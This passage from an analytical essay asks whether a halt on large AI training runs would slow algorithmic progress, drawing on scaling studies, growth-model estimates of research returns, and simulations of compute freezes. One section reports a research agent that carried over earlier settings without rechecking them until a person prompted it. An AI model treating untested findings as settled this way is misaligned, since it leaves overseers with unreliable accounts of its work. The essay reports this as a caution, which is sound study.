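| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
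| Both, with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues see these results as support for dividing the methods into compute-dependent and compute-independent groups. As they expected, the compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse but did almost no harm to the larger one. However, the combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by nearly half when the model merely doubled in size. If the gain kept falling as models grew, these methods might be worth little at the frontier, and small experiments would have overstated their value.

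The experiment also tests the compute-dependent methods on something they weren't mainly designed to improve. Multi-query attention makes inference more efficient by reducing the memory a model needs while it writes, and sparse attention helps with very long texts. The figures for these two methods also conflict with the paper's own definition of gain, which should give at least 1 because both methods reached a lower loss than the unmodified version in the larger model. Two similar model sizes are too few to establish a trend, so the published results on each method are probably the stronger part of the study.

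Measurements of the same algorithm can disagree. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture of experts with about a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought cites two other studies, one that found a sevenfold gain in a run of 10^22 FLOP and one that found a twentyfold gain in a run of 10^20. Each of these studies also found that the gain grows with computation. The measurements a researcher accepts therefore partly determine whether progress seems to depend on scale.

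DeepSeek-V3 is the study's main real-world case. DeepSeek trained it with 2.8 million hours of chip time, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B, a similar or slightly weaker model that Meta trained on better chips. Sanderson and colleagues take this elevenfold difference as evidence that hardware limits can't stop all progress. The comparison is rough, since the models also differed in their data and some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures.

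The DeepSeek case shows that better algorithms can let a smaller training run match a larger one, but not that tiny experiments are enough to find them. DeepSeek relied heavily on its own form of mixture of experts and on a new attention method that saves memory. Barnett estimates that these took 1.2 × 10^23 and 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to develop, respectively. Each amount is well beyond an ordinary university's budget but less than 0.2% of a single run at 10^26 FLOP.

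### Can researchers extrapolate from small runs?

Henry Josephson, who worked on the Chicago study, reads this history as showing that small-scale research misses most of what matters. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), he estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of past efficiency gains, and argues that developing and validating them took large amounts of computation. If so, researchers confined to small runs would find only minor improvements.

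Tom Davidson disputes this, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though the world now has fewer runs at true frontier scale. Josephson calls this a fair point but replies that leading companies' "small" experiments may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many compute-dependent effects.

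That reply is a good argument that limits on hardware, the policy Josephson had in mind, would be strong enough to matter. It does little to support a training halt, because a halt lets companies keep their hundreds of H100s and run the mid-sized experiments he describes.

Researchers extrapolate by testing a method at several sizes and fitting a curve to the results. Suppose method B's gain rises smoothly from 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP to 30 at 10^26. It would then be about 2.1 at 10^21, 3.5 at 10^22 and 6 at 10^23. Four runs, one at each power of ten from 10^20 to 10^23, would take 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP in total, about a thousandth of one run at the legal limit, and would show method B overtaking method A.

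Developers already use small models to choose some settings for large ones. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a technique that keeps training stable as a network gets wider, so that a learning rate (how much each training step changes the parameters) chosen on a small model also works for a large one. Later experiments confirmed that this works, although some network designs disrupt it.

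But small runs can also give a precise but wrong answer, as they did with Kaplan's rule. Later studies traced the error partly to the small size of his models and to how his team counted parameters and scheduled training. The Chinchilla study, which corrected the rule, used about 10^23 FLOP, according to Barnett. By then, the wrong rule had been available to developers for two years. A halt at 10^26 FLOP would have allowed this correction, but a cap near GPT-2's scale would have prevented it.

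*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) explains why no amount of small-scale work fully removes this risk. Many studies have successfully used small models to predict large-scale results, but researchers can confirm that a prediction holds only by checking it in larger runs. In one of the failures the paper cites, experiments on small models stopped reliably showing which training data was best once other training settings changed. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has also observed that many innovations look good in small models but fail in large ones.

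A halt would allow these checks up to the limit, but testing ten methods separately at that size would take as much computation as ten of the largest permitted training runs. Developers would therefore test most ideas at perhaps a hundredth of that size and try only the best at the limit. They would misjudge some ideas this way, as they already do, because nobody tests every idea in a frontier run today.

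A long halt might also produce more discoveries near the limit than the past record suggests. Forethought proposes thinking of algorithms as coming in pools that become accessible as training runs grow. When a halt begins, developers will have only recently reached the largest runs and will have explored the newest pool very little. A long halt would give them years to explore it, but would also keep them from reaching the next pool, and nobody knows whether the newest one contains anything as valuable as the Transformer.

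### Reinforcement learning and data

Most of this evidence concerns pretraining and methods from before 2024. Reinforcement learning has produced much of the progress since then, and the pretraining results may not apply to it.

Reinforcement learning seems to require a model that is already capable, because if a model never solves a problem, there are no successful attempts to reinforce. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) shows this effect on logic puzzles, using a related method in which models learn from their own answers. A 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose only from 7.8% to 8.4%, while a 4-billion-parameter model's rose by 31% relative to its starting accuracy. Epoch AI similarly suggests that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. Still, Forethought finds no conclusive measurement of how the gains from reinforcement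 learning change with scale.

This dependence on scale would be much less of an obstacle during a halt, because developers would still have their largest existing models, which are good enough to learn this way. If the rules allowed post-training, researchers could test a new reinforcement learning method directly on a frontier model instead of extrapolating from a small one.

Exploring on smaller models first could also save computation. *Proxy OPD* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, then transferred what they had learned to a model with 8 billion. The larger model improved on every test. Its instruction-following score rose from 30.6 to 56.3 with help from the 4-billion model, but only to 45.1 with help from the 1.7-billion one. The gains also varied by subject, and 8 billion parameters is still far from the frontier.

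Data work may be even easier to do in small experiments. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training methods and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data gave a gain of 12, compared with 3.7 for better models and training methods. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so researchers could usually work on one without waiting for the other.

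Much of this progress came from trying different ways to filter text and seeing which produced a better model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has noted that automated researchers could run many of these tests. A training halt wouldn't prevent the tests, since each takes little computation.

But the results could again be misleading at scale. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because they have little capacity, while large models can learn from mediocre text and benefit from having more of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that filtering helps less as compute grows and that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Filters that an agent tuned on small models might therefore make a large model worse.

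Patel and Han also warn against concluding that model research mattered little. Its main achievement was arguably making larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and comparing small models can't measure this. During a halt, that kind of work would lose much of its immediate use.

Their experiment didn't cover synthetic data, which is text that AI models generate for training. Existing models give developers an advantage here that pretraining studies from before 2024 largely miss. Epoch AI cites an early example in which a small model, by learning from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training computation. The technique helps a permitted run catch up with existing models. It is less clear whether it can make a new model better than the best model available to teach it.

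Reinforcement learning and data weaken the case that a halt would cut researchers off from the important discoveries. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over a year in which training computation grew little, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. It still expects a shortage of training computation to be a substantial obstacle to very fast progress, because if large gains at a fixed scale were easy to find, researchers would probably have found them already.

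### What AI agents have found in small runs

If the arrival of automated researchers triggers a halt, they would do much of this work during it, so it matters whether they can tell a general improvement from one that works only in their test. Results from the studies published in 2026 are mixed, and nearly all their training experiments used small models.

Agents can improve a small training run. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly edits the training code for a small language model, measures the result and uses it to choose the next edit. The paper reports that the agent beat human experts on a benchmark that runs on a single chip. The agent saved computation by abandoning unpromising experiments early, which helps find quick gains but could discard methods whose benefits appear late.

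A test's time limit can also determine which design wins. In *AlphaLab* (2026), agents designed small language models that had to train within 20 minutes. Deep, narrow networks of 20 or more layers processed less text in that time than wider, shallower ones, so they consistently lost. That result is correct for a 20-minute run, but it is weak evidence about which shape would be better in a three-month run on thousands of chips.

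The clearest example of findings failing to transfer comes from image recognition. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first tuned a network of 5.8 million parameters to sort images into 10 classes, then worked on one of 22 million parameters with 100 classes. Several of its findings reversed on the larger network. For example, mixup, which blends training images together, made the smaller network worse by 0.68 percentage points but the larger one better by 0.77. The agent carried over its old settings without checking them and retested them only after a person prompted it.

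The number of classes changed along with network size, so scale may not be the only cause. The agent's behaviour is more worrying, since an experienced researcher would know to recheck such settings. The paper recommends recording the conditions under which each finding held and automatically retesting the most important findings when those conditions change.

Improvements to scaffolds have transferred better. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an AI system repeatedly rewrote the software around a research agent, testing each version with the cheap model Gemini 3 Flash. The final version also helped two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on a set of programming problems. Gemini 3 Flash with the new scaffold outscored Fable 5 with the old one. The gains were smaller on a second benchmark of machine learning tasks, and for Fable 5 they were within the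 margin of error. Developers under a halt could apply such improvements to their best models immediately.

Agents have also become much better at post-training since the early-2026 tests in which they fell far short of human teams. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of agents turned a small base model into a general assistant that matched or beat the developer's own version on average, without help from a stronger model. They did this mainly by recombining known methods and merging one another's models, although one agent also introduced a change to the reinforcement learning procedure. Skilful recombination may be enough to produce useful gains during a halt, even if it wouldn't produce an advance as important as the Transformer.

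Other agents have been less consistent. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) had agents choose post-training data for three small models, then measured the models on tests not used for tuning. Average scores rose 2.3 points with one agent system and 0.6 with another, but fell 0.3 with a third. Medical and coding scores tended to rise while mathematics scores fell, and later rounds sometimes undid earlier gains.

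All of these training results come from models far below the frontier, so they can't show whether agents' discoveries also work there. A direct test would take methods that agents found at, say, 10^20 FLOP and measure their gains again at 10^22 and 10^24. Each comparison at 10^24 would require one run with the new method and one without it, or at least 2 × 10^24 FLOP in total. A leading AI company could do that during a halt at 10^26, but very few outside researchers could, so the companies may well learn the answer long before anyone else.

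## With computing power fixed, does automated research speed up or fade?

Published estimates allow for automated research to either speed up or fade on a fixed stock of chips. A training halt makes fading more likely, because better software would then add more copies of existing AI researchers but not much better ones. Even if progress fades, it could start at several times its present pace and slow down from there.

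### The growth model

More researchers find ideas faster, but ideas get harder to find as a field advances. Economists combine these two effects in a standard equation, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI software:

g = E^λ / A^β

As before, A is software quality, g is its growth rate, and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of their work overlaps. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling software quality halves the growth rate a given workforce can achieve.

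Suppose both exponents are 1 and a thousand people double the quality of an AI company's software in a year. The same thousand people need two years for the next doubling and four for the one after that. The company has to double its workforce every year to keep doubling quality at the original pace. Agriculture, computer hardware and drug development have all needed more and more research labour to keep progressing at the same rate.

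Automation changes this because better software enlarges the workforce. If AI does all the research, E = kA, and the equation becomes:

g = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β, so the dividing line is r = 1.

If β = 1 and r = 1.5, doubling software quality doubles the workforce, which by itself would make progress 2.8 times as fast. But new ideas also become harder to find, which halves that speed, so the growth rate rises by 41%. If r = 0.5 instead, doubling the workforce makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, and the same halving leaves the growth rate 29% lower than before. Software still improves, but each doubling takes 41% longer than the last.

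### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from history. If software improved at a steady rate while ideas got harder to find, growth in the research workforce must have offset the increasing difficulty. In that case, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research labour. For example, if efficiency triples every year while the workforce doubles, r is about 1.6.

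Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made such estimates for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% credible intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The central values are all above 1, which favours acceleration, but two of the three intervals include values below 1, so fading remains possible.

Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. At these values, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. But a λ of 1.40 looks too high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) assumes that λ can't exceed 1. Scaling both exponents down until λ is 1 leaves r unchanged but weakens the acceleration, so that each doubling would take 82% as long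 as the one before.

Chan and colleagues list several other reasons to distrust the figures. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published in a subfield, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Existing estimates also measure software quality by training efficiency, although inference efficiency determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Nobody knows whether research effort has similar returns in both. Most estimates leave out post-training and scaffolding, so the true r could be higher. Economists have tested these equations only on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in question here.

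The bias that matters most for a halt is again that computing power was growing rapidly at the time. Chan and colleagues conclude that r would be lower if computing power were fixed or grew slowly.

### Experiment compute as a second input

The equation so far leaves out experiment compute. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace experiment compute.

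Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula that combines the two inputs into a single research input, R. If both have equal weight, it is:

R = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is experiment compute and L is research labour. When σ is exactly 1, the formula reduces to the square root of K × L. If K stays at 1 while L grows, R changes as follows:

| Research labour | R if σ = 0.5 | R if σ = 1 | R if σ = 2 |
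|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

With σ at 0.5, no amount of labour can raise R above 2. The exponent on labour is negative whenever σ is below 1, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the compute term. A thousand times as many researchers would produce far more ideas, but most of those ideas would have to wait for time on the same chips.

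Once research input R stops rising, progress eventually fades because nothing offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, lasting acceleration would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers would then make ever faster progress.

When σ is above 1, abundant labour can replace compute almost entirely, and r above 1 is enough for research to accelerate. When σ is exactly 1, labour contributes a constant share of research input, and research accelerates if r multiplied by this share exceeds 1.

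Suppose r is 1.5 and labour contributes half of research input. The product of the two is 0.75, which is below 1, so progress fades. When software quality doubles, so does the labour, but research input rises only 1.41-fold because compute is fixed. Progress would become 1.68 times as fast if ideas were no harder to find. With β at 1, the growing difficulty of finding ideas halves this, leaving the growth rate 16% lower than before the doubling. For progress to accelerate at r = 1.5, labour would have to contribute more than two thirds of research input.

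This calculation works only if 1.5 is the return to all research input. Chan and colleagues define r as the return to labour alone, which should already exclude compute's contribution. But the available estimates come from years when labour and compute were both growing, so they probably include some of compute's contribution. Halving Ho and Whitfill's figures might therefore count the compute shortage twice, while using them unchanged might ignore it.

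### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that when one input becomes relatively cheaper, a company will use more of it, as far as it can substitute that input for the other. If researchers' pay rises by 10% relative to the price of compute, and the company responds by using about 20% more compute per researcher, σ is about 2.

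They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and the computation used for training. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then made two estimates:

| | Baseline | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers need | A quantity of compute | A number of near-frontier experiments |
| Estimated σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.34 | 0.18 |
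| Implication | Labour can replace compute | Labour can hardly replace experiments at all |

σ can't be negative in the growth model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more labour would achieve nothing without a matching increase in experiments.

The estimates differ because compute became cheaper while experiments near the frontier became more expensive. The price of compute fell steeply relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as one would expect if compute can easily replace labour. But frontier runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that experiments were essential.

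Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the estimates. The baseline rests on better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed σ, and it changed σ greatly. Which estimate is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow as frontier training runs do.

The weakest part of the data is experiment compute. No company published it, so the study assumes every company in every year used a third as much computation for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in this ratio would do little harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but changes in the true ratio over time could distort both estimates. The assumption also means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. Training compute therefore enters both sides of the second analysis, which probably helps explain why its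 fit looks nearly perfect.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later, very different estimate by Epoch AI that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. The paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes their earlier findings on σ as inconclusive.

Whitfill and Wu also repeated their analysis with different data and assumptions. The baseline σ stayed well above 1 in most versions, but fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 and 2.58 have very different implications under their own conditions. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds. With equal weights and σ at 0.89, a hundred times as much labour gives about seven times the research input, compared with ten times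 when σ is 1. Research input is capped at more than 300 times its starting level, so a company might not get close to the limit for a long time.

### Can more labour get around the shortage of compute?

In 2025, the main case that software progress could accelerate on fixed hardware came from Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They find that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which puts r above 1. They accept that limited compute for experiments would slow progress but think developers could plausibly work around it. Algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the same chips could run more experiments as the software improves.

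In the growth model, if a doubling of software quality let the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, labour and experiments would double together. Research input would therefore double whatever the value of σ, and r above 1 would again be enough for acceleration.

In Whitfill and Wu's frontier model, this workaround fails if experiments must be a fixed fraction of the size of a frontier run. A better algorithm reduces the compute needed for both the experiment and the full run, so the company can do no more near-frontier experiments than before. But under a halt, the largest permitted run stops growing, so experiments designed for it needn't grow either.

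A halt also frees chips for experiments, but the size of this benefit is very uncertain. If OpenAI had moved all the compute from its final training runs to experiments in 2024, its experiment compute would have risen by a ninth based on Epoch AI's figure, or quadrupled under Whitfill and Wu's assumption.

Extra labour could also make each experiment more useful. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. It asked them to imagine that their company had 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times as much research labour. The interviewees thought progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, but were highly uncertain.

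Most interviewees named the time and compute needed for experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments at their company were already waiting for chips. But interviewees also described many ways to use compute better. Automated researchers could monitor experiments constantly, stop unpromising ones early and remove subtle errors, including badly framed questions that make a whole experiment useless. Small experiments would gain most, because writing the code often costs more than running it. One interviewee expected many more specialised fine-tuned models, since fine-tuning is limited more by talent than by chips.

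They disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit further improvement. Another suggested that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better selection could matter a great deal.

These answers imply a weak link between labour and progress. If progress rises with some fixed power of labour, a 2- to 20-fold speed-up from 900 times the labour puts that power between 0.10 and 0.44. With β at 1, r would lie in the same range, well below the level needed for acceleration. This estimate is rough because the interviewees were judging one enormous jump in labour, not a gradual increase. Forethought also chose them through its own professional contacts and interviewed them in March 2024, before AI agents did much research. But the scenario let compute keep growing at its usual rate, and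 they would presumably have given lower figures for a fixed stock of chips.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid needing to know σ by asking how much more productive AI research becomes when models improve. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They test for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

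They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return to research of 1. Research effort must then double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress steady. Based on the past relationship between compute and scores, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For those 4.5 points to double research effort, each point must raise it by roughly 15%.

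The best available figure is lower, at a 9% gain in productivity per point, compounded. It comes from spreading a fourfold gain over the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A survey of technical workers by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The effect on research as a whole is also smaller than the gain on human tasks, because labour is only one of the inputs.

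But the average may hide a recent increase. If the entire fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points brought a gain of about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing. In one test of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

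The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold a year, for all of AI development. If research effort still triples each year, the tenfold estimate lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, and the feedback would already be strong enough to meet it. The 1.5-fold estimate raises the threshold to about 42%. A halt would probably raise it too, because some past efficiency gains depended on training runs getting larger. The paper also considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, capabilities eventually stagnate if compute stops growing.

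Even feedback above the threshold might produce only a temporary speedup. Suppose two steps each take half of the compute in a training run, and AI researchers make one of them a hundred times as efficient. The whole run becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other step hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as speeding up inference, and least with new model architectures. During a halt, agents may therefore make the fastest progress on inference software, which would let a company run more agents.

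### What changes under a halt

None of these studies models a training halt. The adaptation that follows is an inference from their equations, and its numbers are only illustrative.

If the limit is well below the size of the best existing models, developers can't yet train a better one, so gains in training efficiency can't yet produce better automated researchers. Those gains may eventually produce equally good ones that need less compute to run. Developers usually scale a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. If a new method cuts the training compute needed for a given capability to a quarter, they can reach that capability with half the parameters and half the data. The smaller model needs about half as much compute to run, so the same chips can run about twice as many copies.

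A fourfold gain in training efficiency therefore gives only twice as many researchers. In the growth model, E is now proportional to the square root of A rather than to A, which halves the effective value of r. If compute also contributes half of research input, the effective value of r halves again.

| Starting from r = 1.5 and β = 1 | Effective r | Growth rate after software improves 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
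| No halt, labour is the only input | 1.5 | 5.7 times the starting rate |
| No halt, labour contributes half | 0.75 | 42% of the starting rate |
| Halt, labour is the only input | 0.75 | 42% of the starting rate |
| Halt, labour contributes half | 0.375 | 11% of the starting rate |

Halving Ho and Whitfill's central estimates gives an r of 0.6 to 0.95, which is below 1, so progress would fade under a halt even if compute for experiments were never scarce. Their uncertainty is wide enough that progress could instead speed up, since halving the top of their highest interval still gives an r of 1.6. That would drop to 0.8 if labour contributed only half of research input.

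The effective r could be higher than this for several reasons. Gains in inference efficiency count in full, and post-training can still improve existing models if the rules allow it. If the limit is as high as the largest run so far, developers can still train better models, and the first halving mostly doesn't apply. But r could also be lower. Until a model trained below the limit can match the best existing one, training efficiency adds no researchers of that quality. And if many ordinary researchers can't do the work of a better one, extra copies contribute less than the equation implies.

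A halt on training also doesn't cap the stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued, companies could run more experiments and agents every year, which would offset some or all of the fading. Whether automated research fades under a halt depends partly on whether governments also restrict the supply of chips.

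### How short can the loop get?

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a further reason to doubt that the loop could run away during a halt. In the standard equations, r above 1 leads to infinite growth at a finite date. No researcher takes this literally, but the equations still make acceleration look more extreme than it need be. Ord traces the result to assuming that improvements feed back continuously, when each trip around the loop actually takes time, which he calls the generation time.

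Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit within four years, so software would improve without limit by that date. But if every doubling takes at least a month, only a finite number fit into any period, and infinite growth becomes impossible. Ord proves more generally that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough, though it can still be faster than exponential for a while. He thinks a floor on the generation time is very likely.

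By Ord's estimates, one cycle of the improvement loop takes decades for the lithography machines used to make chips, months for pretraining, and can take seconds for scaffolds. A halt stops pretraining at the largest scale but leaves the fastest loops running. Ord expects those to run out of improvements quickly if the rest of the system doesn't change. He argues that an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold might get somewhat better, but is very unlikely to keep improving without limit while the model inside stays the same.

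He also points out that the usual growth model measures only efficiency, so the explosion it describes is in the quantity of AI labour. He treats this as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. A strict halt would prevent much of that work, so the outcome would probably be closer to the lower bound.

Ord's results also imply that a government can learn only a limited amount in advance from any measurement. Feedback above the threshold today is some evidence that progress will keep accelerating, but the feedback can change as software improves. Near the threshold, small differences in feedback lead to completely different outcomes, and measurements of AI capabilities are far too rough to detect those differences.

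Progress that fades over time can still be fast at first. Whether r is above or below 1 determines how the pace changes, but the starting pace depends on how much research labour the existing models can supply when the halt begins. Ord notes that AI could be dangerous even if automation made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, because each year would then bring a decade of progress.

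## By how much would a halt slow algorithmic progress?

A halt on large training runs alone would probably slow the discovery of better algorithms only a little, because companies would keep most of the computing power they use for research. Larger estimates, such as a fourfold slowdown in AI progress, come from modelling a stricter policy that stops all growth in computing power. Even that policy delays the next milestone much less if it starts only once AI can automate research than if it starts earlier.

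### Freezing all computing power

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives the most detailed estimate, using a simulation of AI progress called the AI Futures Model. In the model, research effort depends on coding labour, experiment compute and research taste. More effort makes software more efficient, though ideas get harder to find. Effective compute determines how capable AI systems are and how much of the research they can do.

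The model's two main milestones are an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff, and a superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In early 2026, one of the model's developers tested what would happen if experiment compute and training compute both stopped growing. The test used the parameter estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the model.

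| | No freeze | Freeze from start of 2027 | Freeze from start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder arrives | 2030 | 2039 | March 2031 |
| Time from there to superintelligence | 1.33 years | Well over 5 years | About 4 years |

The earlier freeze roughly quadruples the wait for the automated coder, while the later one less than doubles it, from 1.2 years to 2.2.

Timing matters this much because a freeze stops compute from growing but takes no chips away. If experiment compute doubles or triples every year, a company that freezes in 2029 has four to nine times as much as one that freezes in 2027. Its AI systems are also much closer to the milestone by then.

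### Where the slowdown comes from

The developer also explained the 2027 result with a simplified calculation. Experiment compute at a leading company grows about threefold a year and human labour about twofold. The model's developers expect these rates to fall to about twofold and 1.5-fold by 2030.

They estimate that ten times as much experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort. A hundred times as much coding labour gives only about twice the effort, which the calculation raises to three times to allow for other research staff. For moderate changes, these estimates amount to:

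research effort ∝ C^0.40 × L^0.24

Here C is experiment compute and L is human labour. At the expected growth rates, compute raises research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.55 a year and labour raises it by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2. With middle values of 1.4 and 1.15, compute accounts for about 70% of the logarithmic growth in effort.

Stopping the growth of compute therefore leaves 30% of the growth in effort. Software progress doesn't drop to 30% of its old pace at once, because researchers have the same chips on the first day of the freeze as on the day before. They lose only the chips that would have arrived later. Using the growth equation from the previous section, and assuming that progress was steady before the freeze, the pace after t years as a share of the old pace is:

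p(t) = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7e^(−0.14t))

This gives 77% after one year, 56% after three, 46% after five and 35% after twelve. The average over twelve years is 49%, close to the developer's estimate that software progress would be about half as fast.

The freeze also stops training runs from growing. If larger runs and better software normally each supply half of the growth in effective compute, and software progress falls to half its usual pace, effective compute grows at a quarter of its old rate, which is the fourfold slowdown.

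This calculation leaves out automation, which has two opposing effects. AI coders add labour, so the loss of compute matters less. But as labour becomes plentiful, experiments become the bottleneck, and in the full model extra coding labour can raise research effort at most about 15-fold. The developer guessed that these effects roughly cancel out.

### How much depends on guesswork

The figure of 2.5 comes from interviews, surveys and the developers' judgement. Nobody has measured it by giving a research team ten times as many chips and comparing the results. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that only some of the model's parameters rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

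Repeating the simplified calculation with other values shows how much this one matters:

| Research effort from ten times the compute | Compute's share of growth in effort | Average pace of software progress over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 52% | 66% |
| 2.5 times | 70% | 49% |
| 4 times | 78% | 39% |

A stricter assumption is that compute is the only input. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) forecasts the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, using a model of this kind in which experiment compute drives algorithmic progress. If all the pre-freeze growth in research effort in the calculation above had come from compute, software progress after the freeze would average about a third of its old pace over twelve years and keep slowing towards zero.

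That forecast explicitly assumes that software doesn't start to improve itself ever faster without more hardware. This simplification is reasonable for studying a chip shortage, but less suitable for a halt that begins because AI systems have taken over research, since that is when such acceleration is most likely.

A complete freeze might therefore cut software progress over twelve years to between a third and two thirds of its usual pace. The effect in the first year or two would be much smaller under any of these assumptions.

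### Stopping only the large runs

A training halt limits the size of each run, so experiment compute can keep growing. This removes the main cause of the software slowdown in the model. A rough comparison, again without automation, looks like this:

| What stops growing | Pace of software progress | Pace of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs only | Close to 100% | About 50% |
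| Training runs and experiment compute | About 50% over 12 years | About 25% over 12 years |

The first row is an inference from the simplified calculation, since the developer didn't test that policy. It fits the same group's estimate that the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay is two to three days.

A halt could slow progress more than the table suggests, partly because the model treats a gain in software efficiency as equally valuable in a run of any size. It therefore omits the value that scale-dependent methods like the Transformer gain only as runs grow.

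The other reason is that a halt can be stricter than a freeze in one respect. Under a freeze, a company can still train a new model with as much computation as it used for its last one. A halt that limits training runs to well below the size of the largest existing run delays any better model until algorithms improve enough to make up the difference.

### What companies could do with the idle chips

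A halt also frees the chips that the forbidden runs would have used. Suppose final training runs take 20% of a company's research compute and experiments take the other 80%. Moving all of the compute to experiments raises experiment compute by 25%. By the rule above, research effort then rises by about 9% (1.25^0.40 ≈ 1.09).

The actual share at OpenAI seems to have been smaller. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 the company spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development ($3 billion for training and $2 billion for research) and $1.8 billion on inference. The research figure is partly a guess, because press reports gave only an annual charge of $1 billion for spending spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two.

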